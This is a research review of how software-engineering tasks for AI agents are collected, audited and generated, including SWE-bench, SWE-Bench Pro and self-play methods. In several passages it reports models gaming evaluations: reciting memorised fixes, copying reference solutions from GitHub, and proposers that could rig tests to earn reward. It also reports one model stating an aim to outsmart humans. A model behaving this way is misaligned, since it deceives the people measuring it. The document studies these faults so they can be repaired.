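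4. Install the old version of the project, add the new tests and run them. Then apply the reference solution and run them again. Keep the task only if at least one test changes from failing to passing.
5. Discard the task if the first run produces errors which suggest that the tests call a function or class that exists only in the reference solution, because nobody could be expected to guess its name.

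This left 2,294 tasks. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the project has 438,000 lines of code, and the reference solution changes 33 lines. The best model in the original evaluation, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

Running the tests twice confirms that the reference solution passes, but not that other correct solutions would pass or that the issue mentions everything the tests check. Step 5 deals with one cause of that problem, but only when it produces a recognisable error message.

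### Training sets built in similar ways

SWE-bench is for evaluating models. To create training tasks, Pan and colleagues applied nearly the same procedure to 11 other Python projects. Installation was the main difficulty, because every old version of a project needs matching old versions of other software. They spent about 200 hours on it and produced 2,438 working tasks. They had extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from a wider group of 358 projects, but left most of them without a working installation.

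Later projects automated more of the work. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a pipeline that works out the installation instructions automatically. *SWE-smith* (2025) uses a program to alter the code of a working project so that some of its existing tests fail, and the model has to repair it. The training experiments in *R2E-Gym* (2025) use only projects that don't appear in SWE-bench, so the model doesn't train on the projects used to evaluate it. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) extended automatic collection to 20 programming languages, and *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) introduced a still larger set, Scale-SWE.

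| Training set | Tasks | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, by Pan and colleagues | 2,438 | 11 |
| *R2E-Gym*, the part used for training | 4,578 | 10 |
| *SWE-rebench* | 21,336 | 3,468 |
| SWE-rebench V2, by Badertdinov and colleagues | 32,079 | 3,617 |
| *SWE-smith* | 50,000 | 128 |
| Scale-SWE, from *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* | 100,000 | 5,200 |

Badertdinov and colleagues also report how many pull requests they lost at each stage. They started with 29.5 million, of which 8.6 million changed tests and 806,000 were also linked to an issue. Excluding less active projects reduced this to 584,000. Only 41,349 of these had a project that their software agent could install and a test that went from failing to passing. After a check on the clarity of the issues and three repeated test runs, 32,079 tasks remained, or about one for every 920 pull requests.

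Requiring a linked issue excludes nine in ten of the pull requests that have tests, so Badertdinov and colleagues released another 120,000 tasks without linked issues. A language model wrote the statement for each of these from the pull request's description and code changes, with instructions not to reveal the solution. Another model checked 509 statements written this way and flagged 23% for containing some implementation detail and 2.4% for explicitly giving away the solution.

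Developers train models on such tasks. The *GLM-5* developers built over 10,000 reinforcement learning environments from pairs of issues and pull requests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 807,693 from pull requests for *SWE-Universe* and also used them in reinforcement learning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE among the sources of its initial task pool, along with tasks bought from vendors.

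### What commissioned tasks cost

Collected tasks cost far less than commissioned ones, which usually cost $200 to $2,000 each. For SWE-rebench V2, installing the projects took about $1,900 in language model calls, or 6 cents per finished task. Building and testing everything took about 50 minutes of computing per task.

Barber and Denain's interviewees said that an especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but that this is rare. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. Labs pay four to five times as much for exclusive access to a set of tasks. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

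The interviewees found it easier to hire experts than to check their work. One said contractors need supervision to make sure they aren't having a language model write the tasks. Another described checking very hard tasks with a blind solve, in which a second person attempts the task without having seen the answer. If no person or model can solve it, the task may be impossible.

The estimate of $2,400 in computing per task comes from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. The company, which sells training tasks, assumes 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens:

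64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

Using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. The figure of 64 attempts is meant to match DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reported 16 attempts per question for R1-Zero, which would reduce the total to $600. Compute would still cost more than the cheapest tasks, but less than many of the better ones.

### Three reviewers per task

In 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team tried to remove the unfair tasks from SWE-bench. They recruited 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task. The reviewers rated how well the issue specified the problem and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. The team excluded a task if any one of its three reviewers gave it a severe rating.

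According to OpenAI, reviewers flagged the problem statement in 38.3% of the tasks and the tests in 61.1%. Altogether, 68.3% of the tasks failed the review. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard test for coding agents.

By early 2026, the best scores had slowed to a rise of six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why, OpenAI went back to the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each one, and a further team rechecked every fault they reported. The results appear in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026):

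| Main fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the statement doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. This is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. o3 solved those consistently, so it is possible to pass their tests, but a model can pass an unfair test by guessing well or remembering the original fix. The research group Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

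### A hidden function name and two hidden issues

One of the 82 tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Part of pylint, called pyreverse, draws diagrams of a program. A user had reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds, and wanted the diagram to show them.

The developer who fixed this put part of the work into a new function named `get_annotation`. The new tests import this function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. A model can make pyreverse show type hints correctly and still fail, because Python stops with an import error before running any test in the file. Step 5 of the SWE-bench procedure should have excluded the task for this reason, but evidently didn't.

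Another task comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` is meant to find numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a. For example, it doesn't return 0 for a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, although 17 divides both 0⁵ and 289.

A model can fix this by adding a check for zero. But the original pull request resolved three issues, and also made the function work when p is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, while the task statement describes only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem and then failed the tests for the other two. This omission shouldn't have happened either, because the procedure is supposed to join the text of all linked issues.

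### Checking all 500 tasks

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) checked the whole benchmark for overly specific tests. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's statement and tests, but not the reference solution, and asked whether a competent developer could write a reasonable, correct fix that would fail the tests. They counted a task as flawed only if both models answered yes.

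They first tried this on 206 tasks from earlier reviews. The two models flagged 89% of the tasks whose tests people had found too specific, and 4% of the tasks that seemed fine. On SWE-bench Verified, the models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. The top 30 agents solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others.

A language model might mistake difficult tasks for unfair ones, so Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude loosen test requirements that the problem statements left open. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the new tests but broken nothing else, 61% passed the loosened tests. Loosening any test lets more patches through, though, including wrong ones. When they made Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of the 2,186 patches that were correct, but most of the gap between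 the two figures probably reflects unfair tests.

Four of the tasks that both models flagged had been on the list of tasks that seemed fine. In one of them, the tests required a deduplicated list to be in a specific order that the statement didn't give. Nearly all the leading agents passed these four tasks anyway. A statement can leave a choice open without causing many failures, as long as most programmers would make the same choice.

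### Fixes that models remember

SWE-bench tasks and their solutions are public, so models may have seen them in training. OpenAI first noticed this when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that staff considered almost impossible to solve from the problem statement alone.

In one of these, the tests for the web framework Django require a new option called `edit_only`, which the problem statement doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the recollection that such an option was perhaps added "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did introduce it in version 4.1, so the model had enough information about later versions of Django to supply the missing requirement.

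OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in SWE-bench Verified, varying its approach over up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, gave details of its statement and the exact change to the code. OpenAI chose these as strong examples and doesn't report the share of tasks each model had memorized.

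Memorization and unfair tests make each other worse. Remembering the original fix is only a shortcut when any correct solution can pass, but it may be the main way to pass when the tests require a name that appears nowhere in the problem statement. OpenAI concluded that scores on the benchmark increasingly measured how much of it a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting them and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

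### SWE-Bench Pro and its one-space statement

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems. They took public tasks only from projects whose licences might discourage companies from training on the code, and bought private code from start-ups for another 276 tasks. People rewrote each statement, added a list of requirements based on the tests, and where necessary listed the function and class names that the tests use. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public. The reference solutions are larger than those in SWE-bench, changing an average of 107 lines in four files.

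The top score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks too, and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Software agents investigated each one by running tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

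In one of the broken tasks, which The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* traces to the Open Library project, the model has to write out entries from a table of contents. The statement specifies the output down to individual spaces and gives an example with one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden test requires two:

| | Required text, with each space shown as · |
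|---|---|
| Statement | `·\|·Chapter 1·\|·1` |
| Hidden test | `··\|·Chapter 1·\|·1` |

A model that follows the statement exactly will fail. In the pylint task, by contrast, the statement was incomplete but not wrong. Adding detail to a statement helps only if the detail is correct, and the people who wrote these requirements made mistakes.

Some of the tests require incorrect behavior. Shortly after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, an independent reviewer used Claude to help check 100 randomly chosen tasks from the benchmark. One came from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Flipt has an operator that should return "true" when a value is not in a list. A bug made it do the opposite, and the project's tests at that time required the wrong result. For the value 3 and the list [5, 3.14159, 4], the test requires "false", although 3 isn't in the list. The developers later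 fixed the operator, but the benchmark had taken its tests from the earlier version, so a model has to reproduce the bug to pass.

The same reviewer found many tests that were too lenient, which is the kind of fault SWE-ABS looks for. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but every test supplies one. The reviewer also found lists of requirements that described the original implementation in far more detail than the tests needed.

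### Repairing the tasks

In October 2026, some of the benchmark's developers published a repaired version. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, so they found something to change in 66% of them:

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the statement doesn't mention | 119 | 22 |
| Statement contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
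| Statement gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Grading software or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total is higher than OpenAI's estimate mainly because it includes 247 tasks with technical faults in grading, such as running far more tests than necessary. The statement and tests disagree in 156 of the 731 tasks (21%). Using two models, Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of the same tasks for overly specific tests, but they had no reliable set of faultless SWE-Bench Pro tasks for measuring false alarms.

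Most of the repairs to statements were short. In a task from vuls, a security scanner, a program has to list the applications on a Mac. If it can't read an application's name, it should use the name of the application's folder. The agents reported `Sample.app`, while the hidden test expected `Sample`. Nobody had told them to remove the ending. Once the statement included that instruction, all five systems the developers compared solved the task, which none had solved before.

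Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 tasks that the last round of automated audits had flagged, or about two hours per task. To check a repair, another engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new statement. Dan and colleagues accepted the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests. Some vendors of training tasks use the same kind of blind solve. Passing shows only that the statement is sufficient for one competent person.

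One audit compared each problem statement with its tests and reference solution. Another examined the failures of strong agents and found 39 faulty or suspicious tasks that the first had missed. It is much easier to notice that a test rejects a reasonable solution when an agent has written one than to think of every such solution in advance. This may explain why three reviewers per task overlooked so much in 2024, when the best agents solved about a fifth of SWE-bench.

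The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. Some of this success may come from memorization, since the original fixes are older than the models. But at least on these tasks, a lack of programming skill can't explain most of the leading systems' failures on the old version.

Newer benchmarks have this problem too. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a benchmark called DeepSWE in June 2026. *TestJack* (2026), a paper on auditing benchmarks, counts 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks as underspecified. These gaps seem less harmful. In the two DeepSWE tasks the paper examines in detail, every audited attempt passed the official tests, because those tests didn't check the behaviour the problem statements left open.

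### Written for colleagues

OpenAI attributes the faults to where the tasks came from. Issues and pull requests are part of a conversation among people working on the same project. The user who writes an issue can expect questions. The maintainers know the project's conventions and may settle details in a long discussion with screenshots and links. The developer who fixes the problem then writes tests for that fix.

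The developers in these examples made reasonable choices. The pylint developer could test `get_annotation` directly because the same pull request introduced it, and everyone who reviewed the tests could also see the function. Fixing three related sympy issues together was also sensible. Problems arise when someone takes the issue and the tests out of the original discussion, gives only the issue to a solver who wasn't part of it, and grades the result with the tests.

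A developer of training tasks can try to restore the missing context. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says its developers built more than 100,000 environments by generating new task descriptions from the reference solution and the tests instead of relying on the original texts. The new description should mention what the tests require, which would have helped with pylint and sympy but not with flipt, where a description based on the tests would make the bug a requirement.

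### What the faults could do in training

The audits measured faults in tasks used to compare models. Training tasks from the same kind of source probably have similar faults, and perhaps more of them, since nobody can review 100,000 tasks by hand. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that a training task can run correctly and still have a statement too vague for an agent to solve it in the way the tests expect. The model's developers had language models check the tasks, rewrote the descriptions they could repair, and dropped the tasks they couldn't fix.

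For SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues had three language models judge whether each issue was clear enough, and kept a task only if all three approved. This removed 20% of the tasks that had reached that stage, but it probably missed many unclear ones. When the team tested various prompts against OpenAI's human reviews from 2024, the prompt they chose detected only 10% of the issues that people had flagged, although 83% of its flags were right. Requiring three approvals should catch more, but the 20% removed is still below the 38% of SWE-bench issues that the human reviewers had flagged.

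After running seven models on 300 of the finished tasks, the team again found tests that relied on names missing from the problem statement. They labelled the tasks by type of fault and compared clean tasks with faulty ones that involved similar amounts of code. Within three attempts, GLM-4.7 solved 34% of the clean tasks and 6% of the faulty ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28% and 8%.

Nobody on the project then trained a model with and without the faulty tasks, so the effect on training is inferred from how the algorithms work. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the pylint task, and six of them display type hints correctly. If none of the six uses the name `get_annotation`, all eight attempts get a reward of 0, and the task only wastes computing time.

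The result is worse if one correct attempt happens to use the right name. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so training makes the five other correct solutions less likely by the same amount as the two wrong ones. Because the statement gives no reason to prefer that name, the model learns mostly noise from the comparison, unless it had some other basis for choosing the name.

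Memory could be such a reason. A model that has seen pylint's later code is more likely to write `get_annotation` if it recalls the original fix than if it works from the issue alone, so the reward would favour recall. Excluding SWE-bench's projects from a training set doesn't prevent this, because the projects it does include are public too. A task like the sympy one could also reward a model for doing work that nobody requested, since only a solution to all three issues passes.

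Egashira and colleagues' model learned to avoid the rejected answer format, but a hidden function name is different in every task, so there is no single rule to learn. Knowing a project's naming habits is a useful programming skill and can help, but it won't reveal an arbitrary choice.

Choosing tasks by solve rate removes only some of these cases. Barber and Denain report that several interviewees wanted a model to solve a task at least 2–3% of the time before they used the task for training. This threshold excludes impossible tasks and some that are only very hard, but it keeps a task with an unfair test if the model sometimes guesses or remembers what the test requires.

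A model with internet access can look up a solution instead of remembering it. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. After they blocked GitHub, it could solve only 237 of those tasks. Blocking the network and deleting later versions of the code from the project's history prevents this copying, but neither measure removes what a model has already learned. Aggarwal and Hu suggest measuring that separately by asking models of different ages to supply the details an issue leaves out, first with the project's code and then with only the issue.

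## Letting the model set its own programming tasks

When people write a task's statement and its tests separately, the two can disagree. If the task consists of a program and the output it produces, running the program gives the correct answer. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained models only on tasks of this kind. One language model sets each task as the proposer and attempts it as the solver, so the tasks can get harder as the model improves, much as AlphaZero faced stronger opponents by playing against itself.

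### How Absolute Zero makes a task

Each task has three parts: a program p, an input i and the output o = p(i). The proposer writes p and i, and the Python interpreter runs the program to get o. The solver then has to supply a missing part:

- Deduction: predict the output, given the program and the input.
- Abduction: find an input that produces a given output, with the program in view.
- Induction: write the program, given some pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description.

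Suppose the proposer writes a program that keeps the first copy of each number, and chooses the input [3, 1, 3]. The interpreter returns [3, 1]. In a deduction task, the solver has to predict this output. In an abduction task, it can give any input that produces [3, 1], such as [3, 1, 3] or [3, 3, 1]. The system checks the answer by running the program on it, so nobody has to list the acceptable answers.

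Induction is the only type in which the solver writes code, and it brings back the ambiguity of "remove the duplicates". A program that sorts the distinct numbers from largest to smallest also turns [3, 1, 3] into [3, 1]. To narrow down the possible programs, the proposer adds a description of its program, and the solver sees half of the input-output pairs while the other half stay hidden. Zhao and colleagues put no constraints on the description, so a vague one can lead to a false reject. This wastes an attempt but does little other harm, because no user needs the program.

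The proposer's reward depends on the solver's solve rate, s:

- 0 if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − s otherwise

The proposer's reward is 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it gets right seven times. The reward is zero if the solver gets every attempt right or every attempt wrong, because it can't learn from such a task. The proposer and solver share parameters, so each update changes both.

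The process can start from a single program that returns its input unchanged. After that, each prompt to the proposer includes a few earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

### Filtering the proposed tasks

A proposed program enters training only if it runs without error, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output twice. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found this filter essential when they trained a model to predict the outputs of its own Python programs. They tried several rewards for proposing programs and for predicting outputs. With the filter, accuracy rose from 14% to 67–71% under every reward. Without it, accuracy fell below 1%, even when the system graded predictions against the interpreter's output.

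Without the filter, the proposer drifted towards programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimal numbers were displayed or other details of the run, so a single recorded output was no longer a fair standard. In a toy language where every program returns one whole number, removing the filter did not cause this kind of collapse, and a solver graded on true outputs stayed near its starting accuracy.

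With the filter in place, Pu and colleagues trained some solvers without correct answers, rewarding them only for giving answers that agreed with each other. These solvers still reached 67%.

Python therefore gives a reliable answer only for programs that the designers have chosen to allow. They make this choice once for all tasks, as with the scoring of drawn chess games.

### Results and the transfer to mathematics

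Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming, and tested them on three code benchmarks and six in mathematics. The overall gain weights the two subjects equally:

| Model size | Code, before | Code, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 | 5.7 |
| 7 billion | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 | 10.2 |
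| 14 billion | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 | 13.2 |

Larger models gained more overall, but the increase comes from mathematics. In code, the largest model gained slightly less than the smallest.

The transfer to mathematics is surprising because the training contained no mathematics benchmark problems. Six 7-billion-parameter models that other groups trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. However, four of them started from a version of Qwen2.5 already tuned to follow instructions, which left them less room to improve. The other two started from the same coding model as Absolute Zero and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, far less than Absolute Zero's 15.2.

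Much of the gain may come from ability the models had before training. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B averages 27.5 in mathematics as a base model and 38.4 after Absolute Zero training, but its developers' instruction-tuned version already reaches 37.0. The 14-billion-parameter coding model also started below the 7-billion-parameter one, which suggests its initial score understated what it could do. This fits the argument by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find.

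Self-play raised the overall score of Llama 3.1 8B by 3.2 points, while an existing method that uses human-written mathematics problems raised it by 4.5. The same model sometimes produced worrying reasoning, including a stated aim to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that a system that sets its own tasks still needs human oversight.

### Self-play SWE-RL: breaking a project and repairing it

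Absolute Zero's tasks are short, self-contained programs. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, an ICML paper, moved self-play into real software projects. The system receives a project's code in a sandbox, with the other software it needs already installed. It gets no issue reports and no instructions for running the tests. One model again plays both roles:

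1. The proposer explores the project, works out how to run its tests, and writes a script to run them and another to read the results.
2. It introduces a bug, either by deleting code or by undoing changes recorded in the project's history.
3. It weakens the tests by deleting or loosening those that reveal the bug.
4. The system validates the task by running it. The chosen tests must pass on the original code, enough of them must fail on the broken code, and the weakening must hide some of those failures. Restoring any one of the changed files must also make at least one failing test pass, which shows that each file contributes to the bug.
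5. The solver receives the broken project with the weakened tests. Its specification is the weakening in reverse, a list of the lines that would restore the original tests. The system deletes the project's history, which could give away the answer.
6. After the solver finishes, the system restores the original test files and runs them. The solver gets +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

Suppose a project has a function that keeps only the first copy of each number, and a test requires [3, 1, 3] to give [3, 1]. The proposer deletes the code that skips repeated numbers, so the function returns [3, 1, 3]. It then deletes the test. The solver sees the deleted test and has to write code that passes it.

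The statement and the check agree in this method because the tests serve as both. The tests can still be incomplete, so the program that sorts from largest to smallest would pass here too, unless another test caught it. The solver can also see the tests that will grade it, so it could write code that handles only the tested inputs.

If the solver fails, its broken repair can become the starting point of a new task. These second-order bugs resemble the mistakes programmers make while trying to fix something. The system does not create higher-order bugs, to avoid repeating earlier ones.

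The proposer's reward builds on Absolute Zero's but includes penalties:

- −1 if the task fails validation
- −0.8 if it is valid but s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

At a solve rate of 0.125, the reward is 1 − 0.225 = 0.775. At 0.5 it is 0.1, and at 0.75 it is −0.35. A valid bug with a solve rate of zero still earns more than an invalid one, so the proposer can learn to pass validation before it learns to judge difficulty.

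The solve rate comes from only about eight attempts, which changes what the proposer should aim for. If the solver's true chance of success is p, all eight attempts fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, and the average reward is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

Very hard tasks earn the proposer little on average, although the reward for a single success in eight attempts looks high. If the solver's chance of success on each attempt is p = 0.125, all eight attempts fail 34% of the time, and the average reward is only 0.16. The average reward peaks at 0.37, when p ≈ 0.26. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2.

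### Gains over human-written issues

Wei and colleagues started from a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. After 150 training steps, self-play had raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro. For comparison, they trained the same starting model on the same projects with issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play model scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training.

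Both benchmarks describe their tasks in ordinary language, but the self-play model's training tasks included no such descriptions. The model therefore became better at changing a project's code without training on written requests.

Self-play's lead is weaker evidence that human-written tasks are worse in general. Measurement noise is about two points on SWE-bench Verified, and both benchmarks contain unfair tests. The human-written training tasks may have had similar faults, in which case part of the lead would come from self-play's specifications agreeing with its tests. Carefully repaired human tasks or a longer training run would make the comparison tougher.

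Wei and colleagues also ran experiments that changed one part of the method at a time. Training only the proposer made the model worse at fixing issues. Training only the solver, on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier self-play, helped less than training both. They attribute the difference to the changing supply of bugs and to what the model learns by making them, such as how to find and run a project's tests.

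The instructions for making bugs also affected how much the solver learned. It learned least when the prompt just asked for a bug, because the proposer tended to change one line, for example by setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Deleting larger pieces of code worked better, and combining deletion with reversing past changes worked best.

Feedback about difficulty had almost no effect. A proposer rewarded with 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one did nearly as well as one whose reward depended on the solve rate. Wei and colleagues suggest that the proposer can learn too little from a single noisy number about what made a bug hard. The tasks still changed during training, because the proposer shares its parameters with the solver, which was improving.

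### Rewards for difficulty

Other projects found a larger benefit from choosing the right difficulty. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, had a model write questions from documents and then answer them without seeing the documents. Their proposer's reward is

exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02), where v = s(1 − s)

Here v is the variance of the solver's results, which is largest when half the attempts succeed. The three rewards rank the same tasks very differently:

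| Solve rate | Absolute Zero | Self-play SWE-RL | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.775 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.35 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.04 |

When Liu and colleagues used Absolute Zero's reward in SPICE, the average score on mathematics and general reasoning was 40.7, compared with 44.9 with their own reward. This doesn't contradict the result for software bugs, since the tasks are different. Absolute Zero's interpreter always gives the right output for an admitted program, but the model in SPICE can misread a document and record a wrong answer. A low solve rate in SPICE is therefore more likely to mean that the question is faulty, so a reward that favours low solve rates may favour faulty questions.

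Solve rate alone can't show whether a hard task is within reach. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, address this with hints. Their proposer writes a complete environment in code, with a starting state, rules for what each action does and a reward. It also writes a hint that gives the main idea but not the answer. The solver plays the environment with and without the hint, and the proposer earns the difference in average reward:

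r(e) = average reward with the hint − average reward without it

In one example, the hint raised the average from 0.30 to 0.65, a difference of 0.35. The difference is close to zero if the solver fails even with the hint or succeeds without it. The final reward gives this difference a weight of 0.4 and gives a weight of 0.6 to a score that is highest when the solver succeeds 40% to 60% of the time.

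SPADE raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning puzzles from 50.2 to 58.3. With an alternative reward, based on how far results departed from the recent average, the score reached 55.9.

A task can also have the right difficulty but teach nothing useful. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) therefore steers the proposer with 146 human-written contest problems that its model had never solved in 100 attempts, even after ordinary reinforcement learning. The proposer writes an easier version of one of these problems, then a harder version of the easier one. This raised pass@20 on new contest problems by 2.5% over Absolute Zero's method, with results broadly similar to those from training directly on human problems.

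*CompassPlay* (2026) needs even fewer human examples. Its proposer gets a higher reward when training on a task would change the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on human solutions to 32 mathematics problems. These solutions never appear in the proposer's prompt, but they determine which tasks count as useful practice.

### How a proposer can win without teaching anything

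A proposer that writes the tests can improve its results by doing something close to changing the rules, which a chess player can't do. Wei and colleagues describe a test that ignores the solver's code and passes at random 20% of the time. The solver can't raise its solve rate on this test, while the proposer gets close to the highest average reward available. Banning random tests doesn't solve the problem, because a test could turn the text of the solver's code into a number and use that number to decide whether to pass, so the same code would always get the same verdict.

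A proposer with less freedom could still settle on one kind of task. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the proposer can add digits whenever the solver improves. The solve rate stays at the preferred level, and the solver practises nothing else. In software, the proposer could hide the same type of bug in increasingly confusing code.

These strategies are theoretical, and a model would have to discover them before they caused trouble. But they mean that more self-play isn't always better, unlike in a two-player game with opposed interests. Wei and colleagues recommend keeping the proposer close to its original instructions and giving it large, varied collections of real code or documents.

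### The dispute over "zero data"

Zhao and colleagues call their approach "zero data" because the reinforcement learning uses no human-written tasks or answers. They argue that people can't keep producing enough good tasks, and that a system more capable than people might learn little from human-set tasks. The interpreter can check answers about an endless variety of programs. Their models improved on human-written benchmarks without training on similar problems.

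Wei and colleagues describe some self-play methods that use almost no outside data as working "impressively but implausibly". They imagine a person who can learn only by interacting with a Python interpreter. That person could master every detail of the language but would never learn the things about real software projects that don't follow from Python's rules. For example, the interpreter can confirm that a function returns [3, 1], but not that a library's users rely on the function to keep the first copy of a repeated item.

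Both sides use models already trained on huge amounts of human text and code. Absolute Zero's proposer can write varied programs only because of that earlier training, so "zero data" describes only the last stage of training. The two sides disagree about whether self-play can rely on that knowledge alone or needs a continuing supply from outside.

Experiments suggest that models setting their own tasks improve more when they can draw on outside documents. SPICE takes both its questions and its answers from 20,000 documents on mathematics and other subjects. It raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 35.8 to 44.9, while Absolute Zero raised it to 40.7. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues found that removing the documents lowered SPICE's score from 43.9 to 40.7.

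SPADE gives its proposer 10,000 mathematics and 5,000 science documents for writing games, and 15,000 documents about code for writing environments that use software tools. Without the documents, the model's best average on the eight benchmarks fell from 58.3 to 53.5. Late in the run without documents, the proposer wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row, which is close to the narrowing Wei and colleagues warn about. Pu and colleagues likewise found that learning levelled off when their proposer could no longer produce enough new problems.

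The evidence is weaker for programming. On LiveCodeBench, the one code benchmark among SPADE's eight, the model scored 43.2 before training, 46.3 after training without documents and 47.3 after training with them. Those documents covered mathematics and science, and LiveCodeBench consists of contest problems, which depend little on any project's conventions. None of these comparisons directly tests the claim about real codebases.

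### What Self-play SWE-RL takes from people

Self-play SWE-RL does not need human-labelled issues or test commands, but every task depends on things people made. People wrote the projects, decided how they should behave, and wrote most or all of the tests that the proposer finds and weakens. Someone had to get each project running in its sandbox, which was the most laborious step in building SWE-Gym. The most effective way of making bugs also uses the record of earlier human changes.

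The project's original behaviour serves as the specification. In the duplicates example, the solver has to keep the first copy because a programmer once chose that behaviour. The method can reuse that decision in many bugs, but it can't check whether the decision was right. If a project contains a bug and a test that requires it, as flipt did, the solver may have to restore the bug to pass.

This reuse could still save a lot of human work. One project can provide many tasks without anyone writing an issue for each, and the proposer can adapt them to the current model. A project can keep providing tasks only while it has behaviour worth breaking and tests that detect the breakage.

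### Starting from a small set of human tasks

Two projects from 2026 start from human tasks and use a model to generate more. *BenchEvolver* (June 2026) begins with a contest problem and its solution. A model first changes the solution so that it needs a substantially different algorithm, then writes a problem statement to match. The system runs the new solution to get the expected outputs for the tests. As a check, a model writes a simple but slow program from the statement alone, and the system compares its outputs with those of the new solution.

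The order of these steps matters. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the new problem before the solution, a reviewing model judged 79.3% of the accepted problems valid. Writing the solution first raised this to 86.2%, and also keeping a record of earlier attempts, as the full method does, raised it to 97.7%.

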